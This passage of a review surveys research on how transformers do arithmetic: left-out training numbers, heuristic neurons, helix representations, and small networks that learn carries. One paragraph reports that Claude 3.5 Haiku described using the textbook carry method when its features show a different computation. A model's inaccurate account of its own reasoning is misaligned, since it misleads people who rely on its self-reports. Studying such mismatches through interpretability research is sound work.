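### Leaving out numbers or digits

Lee and colleagues instead excluded 100, 200 or 500 randomly chosen numbers altogether when they trained a small transformer on three-digit addition, one character at a time. With the answer's digits reversed, the model still added the excluded numbers with essentially perfect accuracy. A matrix-completion algorithm cannot do this, because an excluded number leaves an entire row of the addition table empty. The model must therefore have used the digits inside the numbers.

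Most of the excluded numbers still had close neighbours in training, so this experiment cannot rule out reliance on nearby sums. In a harder and more informative test, Lee and colleagues excluded every number with a 5 in a particular position, then tested the network on sums with a 5 there. The table gives the results for reversed answers and the greatest distance from an excluded number to the nearest permitted one.

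| Position without a 5 in training | Greatest distance to a permitted number | Accuracy on sums with a 5 there | Accuracy with nothing excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | 66.0% | 99.9% |
| Tens | 5 | 94.2% | 99.95% |
| Hundreds | 50 | 85.5% | 100% |

Leaving out the 5 in the units did the most damage, although it should have done the least if the network relied on numerically close sums, because a number such as 235 still has 234 and 236 beside it. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the role of the units column, which receives no carry. They say that what the network learns there transfers to the other columns and that an error there can affect the columns to its left.

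The network could also transfer facts between columns. Its training data had no 5s in the tens column, so it could have learned what a 5 does only from the units and hundreds, yet it got 94% of the test sums right. That is hard to explain if it had learned separate facts for each column. But a fully shared rule would have left accuracy unchanged, and all three exclusions lowered it. The network had apparently learned something in between, which neither "case-based" nor "rule-based" describes.

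### A different design and a hidden rule

The modified transformer that Dong and colleagues tested had no obvious hole. Its added sine and cosine functions change the network's inductive bias, much as assuming the form $f(a) + g(b)$ does in the small table.

Dong and colleagues also compared this design with an ordinary transformer on remainders after division by 5. The ordinary transformer, which had 110 million parameters and 400,000 training examples, learned these less well. Part of its difficulty with modular addition may therefore come from repeating patterns rather than from the missing block. Their Leave-Square-Out tests did not include ordinary addition, so they do not show whether the new design would also have solved the left-out problems there.

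In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tried to use a mathematical proof to rule out reliance on similar cases. The network had to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value is the XOR of its current value and those of its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. This rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry by giving the network no feedback wherever that pattern occurred.

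In binary column addition, the answer digit is the XOR of the two digits and the carry-in. Hiding the XOR output for 111 is therefore like never showing a learner the answer digit for 1 + 1 + 1, a binary counterpart of the missing 4 + 4 + 1.

Changing any one cell in a pattern reverses the output, so the patterns most similar to the hidden one all have the opposite output. When the hidden pattern is 111, whose correct output is 1, the other entries are:

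| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| Two | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 |

Suppose the answer is decided by a weighted vote over the known patterns, with weights $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge w_3 \ge 0$ that never increase with distance. The correct output, 1, gets $3w_2$ votes and 0 gets $3w_1 + w_3$, so the correct output can never win because $w_1 \ge w_2$. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods that predict from similarity, including Gaussian processes.

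A two-layer transformer nevertheless recovered the hidden entry in 8 of 80 runs with 50 epochs of training. It recovered entries it had initially failed to recover in 47 of 60 runs with 220 epochs. Gray analysed two of the fully successful networks and confirmed that they computed XOR.

The proof applies to similarity between the patterns as the network receives them. When Gray measured similarity between the successful networks' internal activations instead, a standard similarity-based method could sometimes find the right answer too. A network can learn a representation in which the useful cases are close together, as in Liu and colleagues' addition model. Gray shows that the network could not have found the answer from the original similarities alone.

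Training gave the network indirect evidence about the hidden entry. The network had to predict four steps in a row, using its own predictions as input, so a wrong value at a hidden position led to errors at later positions where it received feedback. It needed this signal to succeed. On a related rule with more entries, the network succeeded in all ten runs when it passed on its predicted probabilities, in one of ten when it first rounded them to 0 or 1, and in none when it predicted only a single step.

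By contrast, none of GPT-2's training sums used the step 4 + 4 + 1, so a wrong value for it could not have caused an error in training. Gray's result is therefore consistent with the triangular holes, but it refutes the general claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples.

In a second test, Gray trained a small transformer on chains of two operations, such as XOR followed by OR, and left out one of the 49 possible pairs. The training data included both operations in other pairs, so the model only had to combine familiar operations. On the four left-out pairs that Gray examined most closely, accuracy was between 28% and 73% when the training examples included the intermediate steps, and between 6% and 33% when they did not.

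Both experiments show what a transformer can learn, but not what language models do when they add. Gray makes the same qualification and accepts that transformers often rely on interpolation where it works.

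## What do pretrained language models do internally when they add?

Removing problems from the training data shows what a model depends on, but not how it arrives at an answer. Several research groups have studied how general-purpose language models with no special training in arithmetic add internally. None of the groups reports a step that works out a carry and passes it to the next column. The models seem to combine exact information about the last digit with an estimate of the sum's size.

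### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues analysed Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300, and kept only prompts whose numbers and result were each a single token.

The researchers first looked for the circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task. Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at each token separately. Using activation patching, they replaced one component's output on "226 − 68 =" with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other prompt's answer, 38, more likely, the component was important.

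In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition. Three heads that are used for all four operations copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position, the equals sign. The MLPs in the second half of the 32 layers then produce the answer. Probes could read the answer accurately only at that position and only from layer 16 onwards.

To check the circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations. Let $N$ be the score the model gives the correct answer, divided by the highest score it gives any answer. The circuit's faithfulness is then

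$$F = \frac{N(\text{circuit}) - N(\text{nothing})}{N(\text{whole model}) - N(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. Llama3-8B's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operations. It needed only about 200 neurons in each of the later MLPs, or 1.5% of them. But $N$ stays close to 1 when a wrong answer only just beats the right one, so high faithfulness does not guarantee correct answers. The researchers also used only problems that the model solves, so the figure says little about its errors.

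They then plotted when each important neuron was active and found five kinds of pattern, which they call heuristics.

| Heuristic | The neuron is active when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | The first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits are in certain places | The result has a 6 in the tens place |
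| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same | 68 − 68, where the neuron raises the score of 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four values (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Neurons that respond to both numbers often raise the scores of the matching answers directly, while those that respond to only one often provide information for later layers.

Column subtraction of 226 − 68 has to borrow from the tens because 8 is larger than 6, and forgetting the borrow gives 168 instead of 158. Llama3-8B has a neuron in layer 24 that is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those results. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, the two together would favour 158, 168 and 178. A third neuron could then separate 158 from the other two by favouring results from 130 to 160, or results with a 5 in the tens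 place. The model would output 158 if 158 had the highest total score, and no neuron would have to represent the borrow.

Nikankin and colleagues labelled a neuron with a heuristic if at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most strongly fitted that heuristic. They were able to label 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They came up with the categories by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that the model may not use such human categories.

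Two experiments tested whether the labels identify what the model relies on. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons with a given label. Average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the label, and by less on other problems. In the second, they switched off neurons from the heuristics that should apply to a particular problem. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. The labels therefore predict which neurons the model needs for a problem, although the heuristics overlap enough that the model can often still solve it without one of them.

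The same researchers also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. The heuristics built up gradually, and switching them off ruined accuracy even at the earliest stage when the model could do arithmetic well. They found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics had replaced.

### Why the heuristics fail

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The neurons whose heuristics applied to a problem added slightly less in total to the correct answer's score when the model got the problem wrong. The wrong problems had more of these neurons on average, so the errors don't seem to come from a lack of applicable heuristics. Some neurons fail to respond to a problem they should cover, and others respond but add little to the correct answer's score.

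The difference was small, and the comparison leaves out the support for the wrong answer the model gave. The researchers also didn't examine whether the failures occurred on problems with carries. Still, the heuristics suggest how an error that looks like a missed carry could arise. For 47 + 48, neurons for the last digit would support 85, 95 and 105 equally. If the range neurons are active for results from 80 to 110, they don't distinguish between these answers either. Slightly too much support for 85 would then produce the same mistake as forgetting to carry the 1.

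Nikankin and colleagues place this mechanism between memorisation and an algorithm. Many partial rules contribute at once, and the answer depends on their total. There are over 90,000 sums of two numbers up to 300, and each neuron responds to many of them, so the mechanism is not a store of solved problems. It also differs from the school algorithm because no sequence of steps guarantees the answer.

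That does not exclude case-based reasoning in Hu and colleagues' sense, because Nikankin and colleagues did not remove any problems from training. A neuron that responds to all even numbers might work equally well on a block of sums missing from the training data, but one that responds only to a small region of the grid might never form if the training data had no sums there.

The account also doesn't explain how a neuron comes to respond to results between 150 and 180. An earlier part of the network must have combined the two numbers.

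### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right, respectively.

They describe the activations for a number $a$ as a linear transformation of nine values:

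$$B(a) = \left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

with one cosine and one sine for each of the four periods $T$. Each pair places the number on a circle. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point. The first value, $a$, increases steadily, and a circle combined with a steady rise is a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it one sum and inserted the fitted helix for a number from a different sum. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the different sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. Inserting a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much harm as removing the activations entirely.

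They propose that the models add by rotation, using the Clock algorithm that Zhong and colleagues described in small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a + b$, and the later MLPs convert that helix into scores for possible answers. How the MLPs perform the rotation is still unknown. The helix for the sum explains less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B than of the other two models, so Llama may use additional methods.

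Adding by rotation on the circle with period 10 loses the carry. Each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 + 8 is a turn of 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 5. The full turn is the carry, but the final position is the same with or without it. The tens digit has to come from the circle with period 100, where 47 + 48 ends at 95, with the carried ten already included. For 57 + 58 = 115, that circle gives only 15, and the steadily increasing part of the helix would have to indicate that the answer is over 100.

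A simplified calculation shows where this method is weak. Suppose each circle gives a candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/T)$, and all four circles count equally. For 47 + 48 the scores are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 or 97 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
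| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

Answers that are off by ten score just below the correct answer, because only the largest circle lowers their score. This also happens in sums without a carry, such as 42 + 43.

GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether failed carries were responsible. If so, the units digits should add up to at least 10 more often in the sums whose answers were ten too low than in the other errors. They found no significant difference.

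The test is fairly strong. The other errors included answers that were ten too high, which an unnecessary carry would produce in sums whose units digits add up to less than 10, so failed carries should have made the two groups very different. There were also plenty of errors to compare, since GPT-J got about 1,950 sums wrong and gave a number for more than half of them. For this model, an answer that is ten too low is not evidence of a dropped carry.

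Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the last stage, in which the model converts the helix into scores for possible answers. These scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers ten away from the correct one also score highly. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers were more often too low than too high.

Adding by size alone would be even less reliable. A straight line fitted GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding along that line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got over 80% right. The circles with short periods fix the last digit precisely, so the weak point is choosing the right multiple of ten.

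### Are the two accounts compatible?

The heuristics and the helix partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to a remainder could be using one of the helix's circles, and one that responds to a range could be using the largest circle or the steadily increasing part of the helix. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of the most important neurons with waves of the four periods. With the fitted inputs in place of the real ones, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

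However, the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 do not explain every neuron. Nikankin and colleagues found one in Llama3-8B that responds to subtractions whose result is divisible by 8, and no combination of those periods identifies the multiples of 8. They regard such periodic features as only part of the mechanism.

Zhou and colleagues had earlier found a similar split in a fine-tuned GPT-2 model. Its MLP layers mainly estimated the size of the answer, while its attention layers mainly computed remainders, such as whether the answer was even. In GPT-J the MLPs do most of both computations, so the roles of the two layer types seem to vary between models.

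More recent work on Llama-3.1-8B strengthens the case for a reusable mechanism. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, but it answers by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by counting around the circle. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same work by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, locates the addition in layer 18, where the model works out the sum separately for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

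Changing the sum on all the circles at once changed the month the model gave, though the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size. The shared mechanism counts against the idea that the model recalls whole written sums. The model could still depend on training examples, because it may have needed many examples of addition to build the mechanism.

### A rough estimate and an exact last digit

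Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. The evidence comes from its features, patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable property, such as a number ending in 6. For 36 + 59, one path combines "near 36" and "near 60" into a sum near 92. The other combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into a sum that ends in 5, and together the two paths give 95.

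The second path works like a table of one-digit sums, but it keeps only the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15. The carry is implicit in the estimate of 92, since the closest number ending in 5 is 95. An estimate below 90 would give 85, as if the model had forgotten the carry, and one above 100 would give 105. The estimate has to be within five of the true sum for the answer to be correct, whether or not the units column produces a carry.

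Suppressing parts of the computation supports this division. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9, and the estimate stayed mostly intact. With the "ends in 9" features suppressed, it answered 91, although two numbers ending in 6 should give a sum ending in 2. The paths can be disrupted one at a time, but the results don't always match the description.

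The reason for a table of digit pairs is mathematical. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. If the inputs describe the two numbers separately, this sum has the form $f(a) + g(b)$. For any such function,

$$[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]$$

A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means no single step can detect that a sum is exactly 5, so the network needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits.

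Detecting a carry is easier in this respect, because a single feature could do it by computing $a + b - 9.5$, which is above zero exactly when two digits total 10 or more. So if a model lacks a carry step, that doesn't show that transformers can't represent one.

The last-digit table closely resembles the unit rules of column addition. Its entry for 6 and 9 is also active outside written sums. For example, when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal, the entry helps predict the year 1995 if the year before the first volume was 1959. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. In the rough path, by contrast, a feature for "near 36 plus near 60" covers only a small region of the grid of sums. If Claude depends on nearby training sums, it likely does so in this path, but testing that would require retraining the model without those sums.

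When asked how it got 95, Claude gave the standard textbook explanation, that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This does not match the computation seen in its features, so a model's own account of carrying is poor evidence that it carries.

### Separate codes for each digit

A model that instead represented each digit of a number separately would need an explicit carry to add. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) trained a separate probe for each digit of a number in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each probe maps the activations to a point on a circle with ten positions, one for each value of the digit.

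The probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, on numbers they had not been trained on. A probe that predicted the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. Llama's tokens, unlike Mistral's, don't force it to separate the digits.

To test whether Llama uses these codes, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the code for one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Doing this to the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. When they changed the number along a straight line instead, the model gave the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit codes therefore influence the answer, but the model probably has other information about the number.

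Whether a model needs to carry depends on how it represents the tens. If it represents them as a separate digit, adding the tens of 47 and 48 gives 8, and the model must add the carry to get 9. If it instead represents each number as a position on a circle with period 100, 47 lies most of the way from 40 to 50, so adding the positions of 47 and 48 gives 95 without a carry.

These representations are hard to distinguish with probes, because a probe could read the tens digit from a circle with period 100 by shifting the circle slightly and rounding to the nearest ten. GPT-J's errors suggest that it uses the continuous version, because separate tens digits would make sums with a carry more likely to come out ten too low.

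Levy and Geva also looked at Llama's errors when it added seven numbers. Most were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and when it added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit. They attribute this to the model encoding each digit separately, so that an error resembles misreading a digit. But wrong carries would also produce multiples of 10 and 100, as would a poor estimate of the sum's size combined with a correct last digit, so the size of an error alone doesn't identify its cause.

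### Removing weights linked to memorisation

If models add by recalling stored problems, removing the parts of the network that store memorised text should harm their arithmetic. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

Their method measures curvature, which is how sharply the model's average prediction error rises when its weights change in a given direction. Curvature is high for directions the model uses on many different texts and low for directions that matter only for a few memorised passages, since changing the latter has little effect on the average. The researchers removed low-curvature directions from the MLPs in three late layers. Afterwards, the model could recite 3.4% of a set of memorised passages, down from 99.9%.

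The effect on other tasks varied widely. The figures below give performance as a share of the original model's.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Editing the model hurt arithmetic more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote exactly the same steps as before but ended with 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260. It got the hundreds digit right and the tens digit wrong, whereas dropping the carry would have given 160.

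Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or it may calculate with precise components that few other tasks use. The last-digit table in Claude would be such a component, since it is specialised but applies to many sums. Memorised problems and specialised components would both have low curvature, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Comparing common sums with rare ones might help. The edit damaged rare facts more than common ones, but Merullo and colleagues do not report the same comparison for arithmetic.

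### Sums that fit in one token

In most of these experiments, as in the direct-answer tests on GPT-2, each number and answer is a single token. This means they rarely show a carry between written digits, although they can show how a model selects 95 over 85.

In the two main studies, Nikankin and colleagues say that models with one token per digit might lead to different conclusions, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B, which reads digits separately, must need further steps to combine them. Levy and Geva examined one such model, Mistral 7B, but studied only how it represents numbers, not how it adds them.

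None of these studies covers sums as long as those on which Bie and colleagues found errors at column totals of 9 and 10. If a model also used rough estimates on long sums, it would make the most errors when the digits to the right add up to just under or just over the amount that produces a carry. The errors Bie and colleagues found would then have the same source as GPT-J's answers that are off by ten. To check this, researchers would have to trace the computation across several output tokens, as Dalton tried to do for written working in Olmo-3. So far, the clearest accounts of how a transformer carries come from small networks trained only on arithmetic.

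## Can a transformer learn to compute a carry?

Small transformers trained only on arithmetic can learn to compute carries, and researchers have located the parts of several such networks that do it. Unlike most of the pretrained models in the experiments above, these networks use one token per digit, so they have to pass a carry from one written digit to another.

### A network that looks at three columns

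Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. The model wrote the answer highest digit first, without intermediate steps. The training data covered about 1.8 million of the ten billion possible sums, so most test sums had no close neighbour in it.

They divided addition into five subtasks. The first three concern a single pair of digits, and the last two combine columns.

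| Subtask | What it works out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base Add | The last digit of the pair's sum | 7 + 8 gives 5 |
| Make Carry | Whether the pair adds up to 10 or more | 7 + 8 does |
| Make Sum 9 | Whether the pair adds up to exactly 9 | 4 + 5 does |
| Use Carry | The digit after adding a carry from the next column | In 47 + 48, the tens digit goes from 8 to 9 |
| Use Sum 9 | Whether a carry passes through a column that adds up to 9 | In 45 + 55, it passes through the tens |

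To write the digit in column $i$, the network seems to combine information from three columns. One head supplies the Base Add result for column $i$. Another indicates whether the next column to the right makes a carry, adds up to 9 or does neither, and the third indicates whether the column after that makes a carry. The network then uses this carry-in:

$$\hat{c}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{i-1}+b_{i-1} \ge 10 \\ 1 & \text{if } a_{i-1}+b_{i-1} = 9 \text{ and } a_{i-2}+b_{i-2} \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

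Quirke and Barez tested the heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average. On sums with no carries, replacing the Base Add head's output raised the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. They suggest that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each of the 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 possible combinations of the heads' results, but they did not test this.

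This rule solves 45 + 55 but fails when a carry passes through two columns. In 445 + 555, the tens and the hundreds both add up to 9. The rule computes the thousands digit from those two columns alone, so it misses the carry from the units and gives 0 instead of 1. Quirke and Barez predicted this kind of failure from their analysis and then confirmed it.

The rule also predicts the network's error rate. In random five-digit sums, a carry can start in any of three columns and pass through the next two, which happens in 3 × 0.45 × 0.01 = 1.35% of cases. The follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, reports that a one-layer network of this kind got 12,621 of a million test sums wrong, or 1.26%. This is close to the prediction if the test sums were random. The paper's example of an error, 0901 for 555 + 446, would come from a rule that uses digits no more than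 one column to the right, but such a rule would fail on about 17% of sums.

These carry errors come from the size of the network, not from a lack of similar training sums. Quirke and Barez had already added extra sums with long carry chains to the training data. The follow-up found that adding even more of them made training faster but did not reduce the final loss. Extra heads in the single layer did not reduce it either, but a second layer with three heads solved the problem.

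### Working out a long chain from the left

The deeper networks in the follow-up can find the leading digit of a sum such as 555 + 448 = 1003. The paper proposes that they give each column one of three carry states:

$$T_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i + b_i \le 8 \\ 1 & \text{if } a_i + b_i \ge 10 \\ U & \text{if } a_i + b_i = 9 \end{cases}$$

$U$ means the carry is still uncertain. In the units column, which receives no carry, a sum of 9 counts as 0. To combine two neighbouring states, the network keeps the left one unless it is $U$, in which case it takes the right one. For 555 + 448, the states are $U$, $U$ and 1. Combining the first two gives $U$, and combining that with the units state gives 1, so the answer starts with 1. The method works from left to right and gives the correct carry for a chain of any length.

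The researchers trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten mistakes per million test questions. These included two-layer networks that added numbers with up to 13 digits. Of the 29 accurate networks, 27 could add, and all 27 had components for every subtask the method requires, though not always in the same heads.

In four networks, the researchers also tested whether these components cause the answer. When they swapped in activations that changed only the deciding carry, only the affected digit changed. Swaps that left the carry the same did not have this effect. Dalton had tried to control a carry in a similar way in Olmo-3, with little success.

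In one five-digit network, the researchers kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the rest with their average activations. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead. When they kept the original 48 and replaced the rest with activations from other sums, the network retained 62%, so those 48 components are probably not the whole mechanism.

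The training data helped, because the researchers had altered 60% of it to include more hard cases, such as long carry chains. They don't claim that large language models use the same method, and they point out that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds differently.

### Switching off the carry

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied two-layer networks that added three-digit numbers with answers below 1,000. Most of these networks produced all the digits of the answer at once, so the order of writing played no part. Kruthoff divides the school method into four steps and locates each in the network:

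1. The first layer adds the two digits in each column.
2. The first layer also separates columns that add up to 10 or more from the others.
3. The attention heads in the second layer determine which columns receive a carry.
4. The final MLP adds the 1.

The evidence for the last step is especially clear. With the final MLP switched off, the network still got 90% to 96% of the digits right in sums without carries. In columns that needed a carry, at most 14% of the digits were right, and adding 1 to the network's digit gave the correct digit in 86% to 100% of cases. The damaged network could still add each pair of digits but left out the carry.

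With the most important head in the second layer switched off, the network still added a carry wherever one was needed, but it also added one in roughly half of the columns that did not need it. Damage to two parts of one mechanism can therefore produce digits that are one too low in one case and one too high in the other.

This mechanism did not extend to longer numbers by itself. When Kruthoff trained networks on three-digit sums with room for more digits, the networks got only 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data brought accuracy close to 100%. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the initial low accuracy counts against rule-based reasoning, because a rule should work at any length. But 100 examples are too few to provide similar cases for most six-digit sums, so the network must have reused what it had learned from shorter ones.

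Kruthoff also looked for the mechanism in three language models with seven billion parameters each. On four-digit sums, Alpaca was 33% accurate, Llemma 87% and Zephyr 85%. Switching off two attention heads in each model sharply reduced its accuracy, to 30% for Llemma. Llemma's activations separated columns by whether they added up to 10, and in some layers by whether they needed a carry. Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive. It shows that the information is present, but he did not change a carry inside Llemma to see whether the answer changed accordingly.

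A carry step can also be hard to recognise in a network that has one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers that add two-digit numbers correctly. One was trained with a penalty that makes each token attend to few others. In the published examples, this network attends first to the two digits it has to add, and then to the carry only when there is one. The network trained without the penalty spreads its attention so widely that no such pattern is visible.

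### Which digits does a network learn first?

A transformer can learn to add in the opposite order to pupils, who start with the units. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained networks with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, even when they had to write the units first.

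The researchers explain this by looking at which answer digits can be predicted from a single input digit. A large hundreds digit makes a large thousands digit in the answer more likely. In the lower columns, a single digit doesn't help predict the answer digit, because the other three are random. It does help once the carry out of the column is known. For example, if a column contains a 9 and passes on no carry, its total can be at most 9, so the answer digit must be 9. On this account, learning the higher digits makes a network represent carries, which then help it learn the lower digits.

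To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks then failed to learn the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. They also failed when the thousands digits were correct but excluded from the loss, so the random labels did not cause the failure. These networks wrote the units digit first, and it does not depend on the thousands digit, so a learner using the school method would have had no trouble with it.

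Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found a learning order closer to that of pupils. Their single-layer networks added two five-digit numbers and learned the units digit much faster than the others. Of the subtasks, the networks learned to add a pair of digits first and to use a carry second. They were last to learn columns that both receive a carry and pass one on, as in Qiu and colleagues' earlier work on multiplication.

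The number of addends may explain the difference. With two numbers, the units digit depends on one of 100 pairs of digits, which a network can memorise. With four numbers, there are 10,000 combinations. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues' networks learned the units digit early when they multiplied a long number by a single digit, where it again depends on only two digits. However, knowing one digit also helps more in predicting the units digit of a product than of a sum. If one digit is 5, for instance, the product must end in 0 or 5.

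With three heads, Qiu and colleagues' network got 99.9% of random sums right. Sums in which a carry passes through two columns make up 1.35% of the total, so the network must have solved most of them. Quirke and Barez's rule fails on all of these sums, so it describes what their own network learned, not a fixed limit on one-layer networks with three heads.

The order of learning does not show whether a network uses rules or cases. Long carry chains are rare and depend on several columns, so a network should master them late either way. But Zhao and colleagues' results show that a network can reach correct answers without learning the steps in the order the school method needs them. They found the same order, highest digit first, in a network with 100 million parameters and in the pretrained model Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the task.

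### Storing and fetching partial products

Multiplication is harder for a network. Bai and colleagues trained two-layer networks to multiply four-digit numbers, with all digits written lowest first. After ordinary training on 80,800 problems, a network got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly and the third-lowest later, but it never learned the other four. A 12-layer network did no better.

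The same small network reached 100% on 1,000 test problems with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples include written partial products and running totals. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360, with a running total of 408. With each pass through the data, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remain and the network has learned to answer directly.

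Bai and colleagues then looked at how the network did this. For the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015, the products are 3 × 5 = 15, 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 0 = 0. Adding the carry of 1 from the tens column gives 19, so the digit is 9. In the network's first layer, each attention head attends to one pair of digits at a time, and the layer stores information about their product at that position in the text. When the network is about to write a digit, the heads in the second layer attend to the positions where the products for that column are stored.

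A probe could read the column total, including the carry-in, much more accurately in this network than in the one with ordinary training. The researchers used this finding to correct ordinary training. They added a second objective, which made the network predict the column total $t_k$ whenever it wrote a digit:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} (\hat{t}_k - t_k)^2$$

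Here $\hat{t}_k$ is the network's estimate of the total and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new objective. The full version averages this term over two attention heads. With this change, the two-layer network got 99% of products right without training on written working.

Ordinary training had therefore failed even though the network was large enough to learn the task and the training problems were sufficient for learning it. Dziri and colleagues' long and expensive training on direct answers could have failed for the same reason. If so, their result is better evidence about how the models were trained than about whether transformers can only match problems they have seen. The 80,800 training problems are also only about a thousandth of all products of this size, so the successful networks can't have relied on close neighbours for most test problems.

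Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit depends on many digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line. Wei lays out the products of binary digits on a two-dimensional grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this step from numbers with two to six binary digits and, by repeating it, correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers, which had up to 4,096 binary digits.

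That network was not a transformer, and its training included the correct result of every step, so it did not have to discover the method. Small transformers on the same grid also learned the single step perfectly, but they failed on larger numbers when they had to repeat it many times.

### A space between the digits

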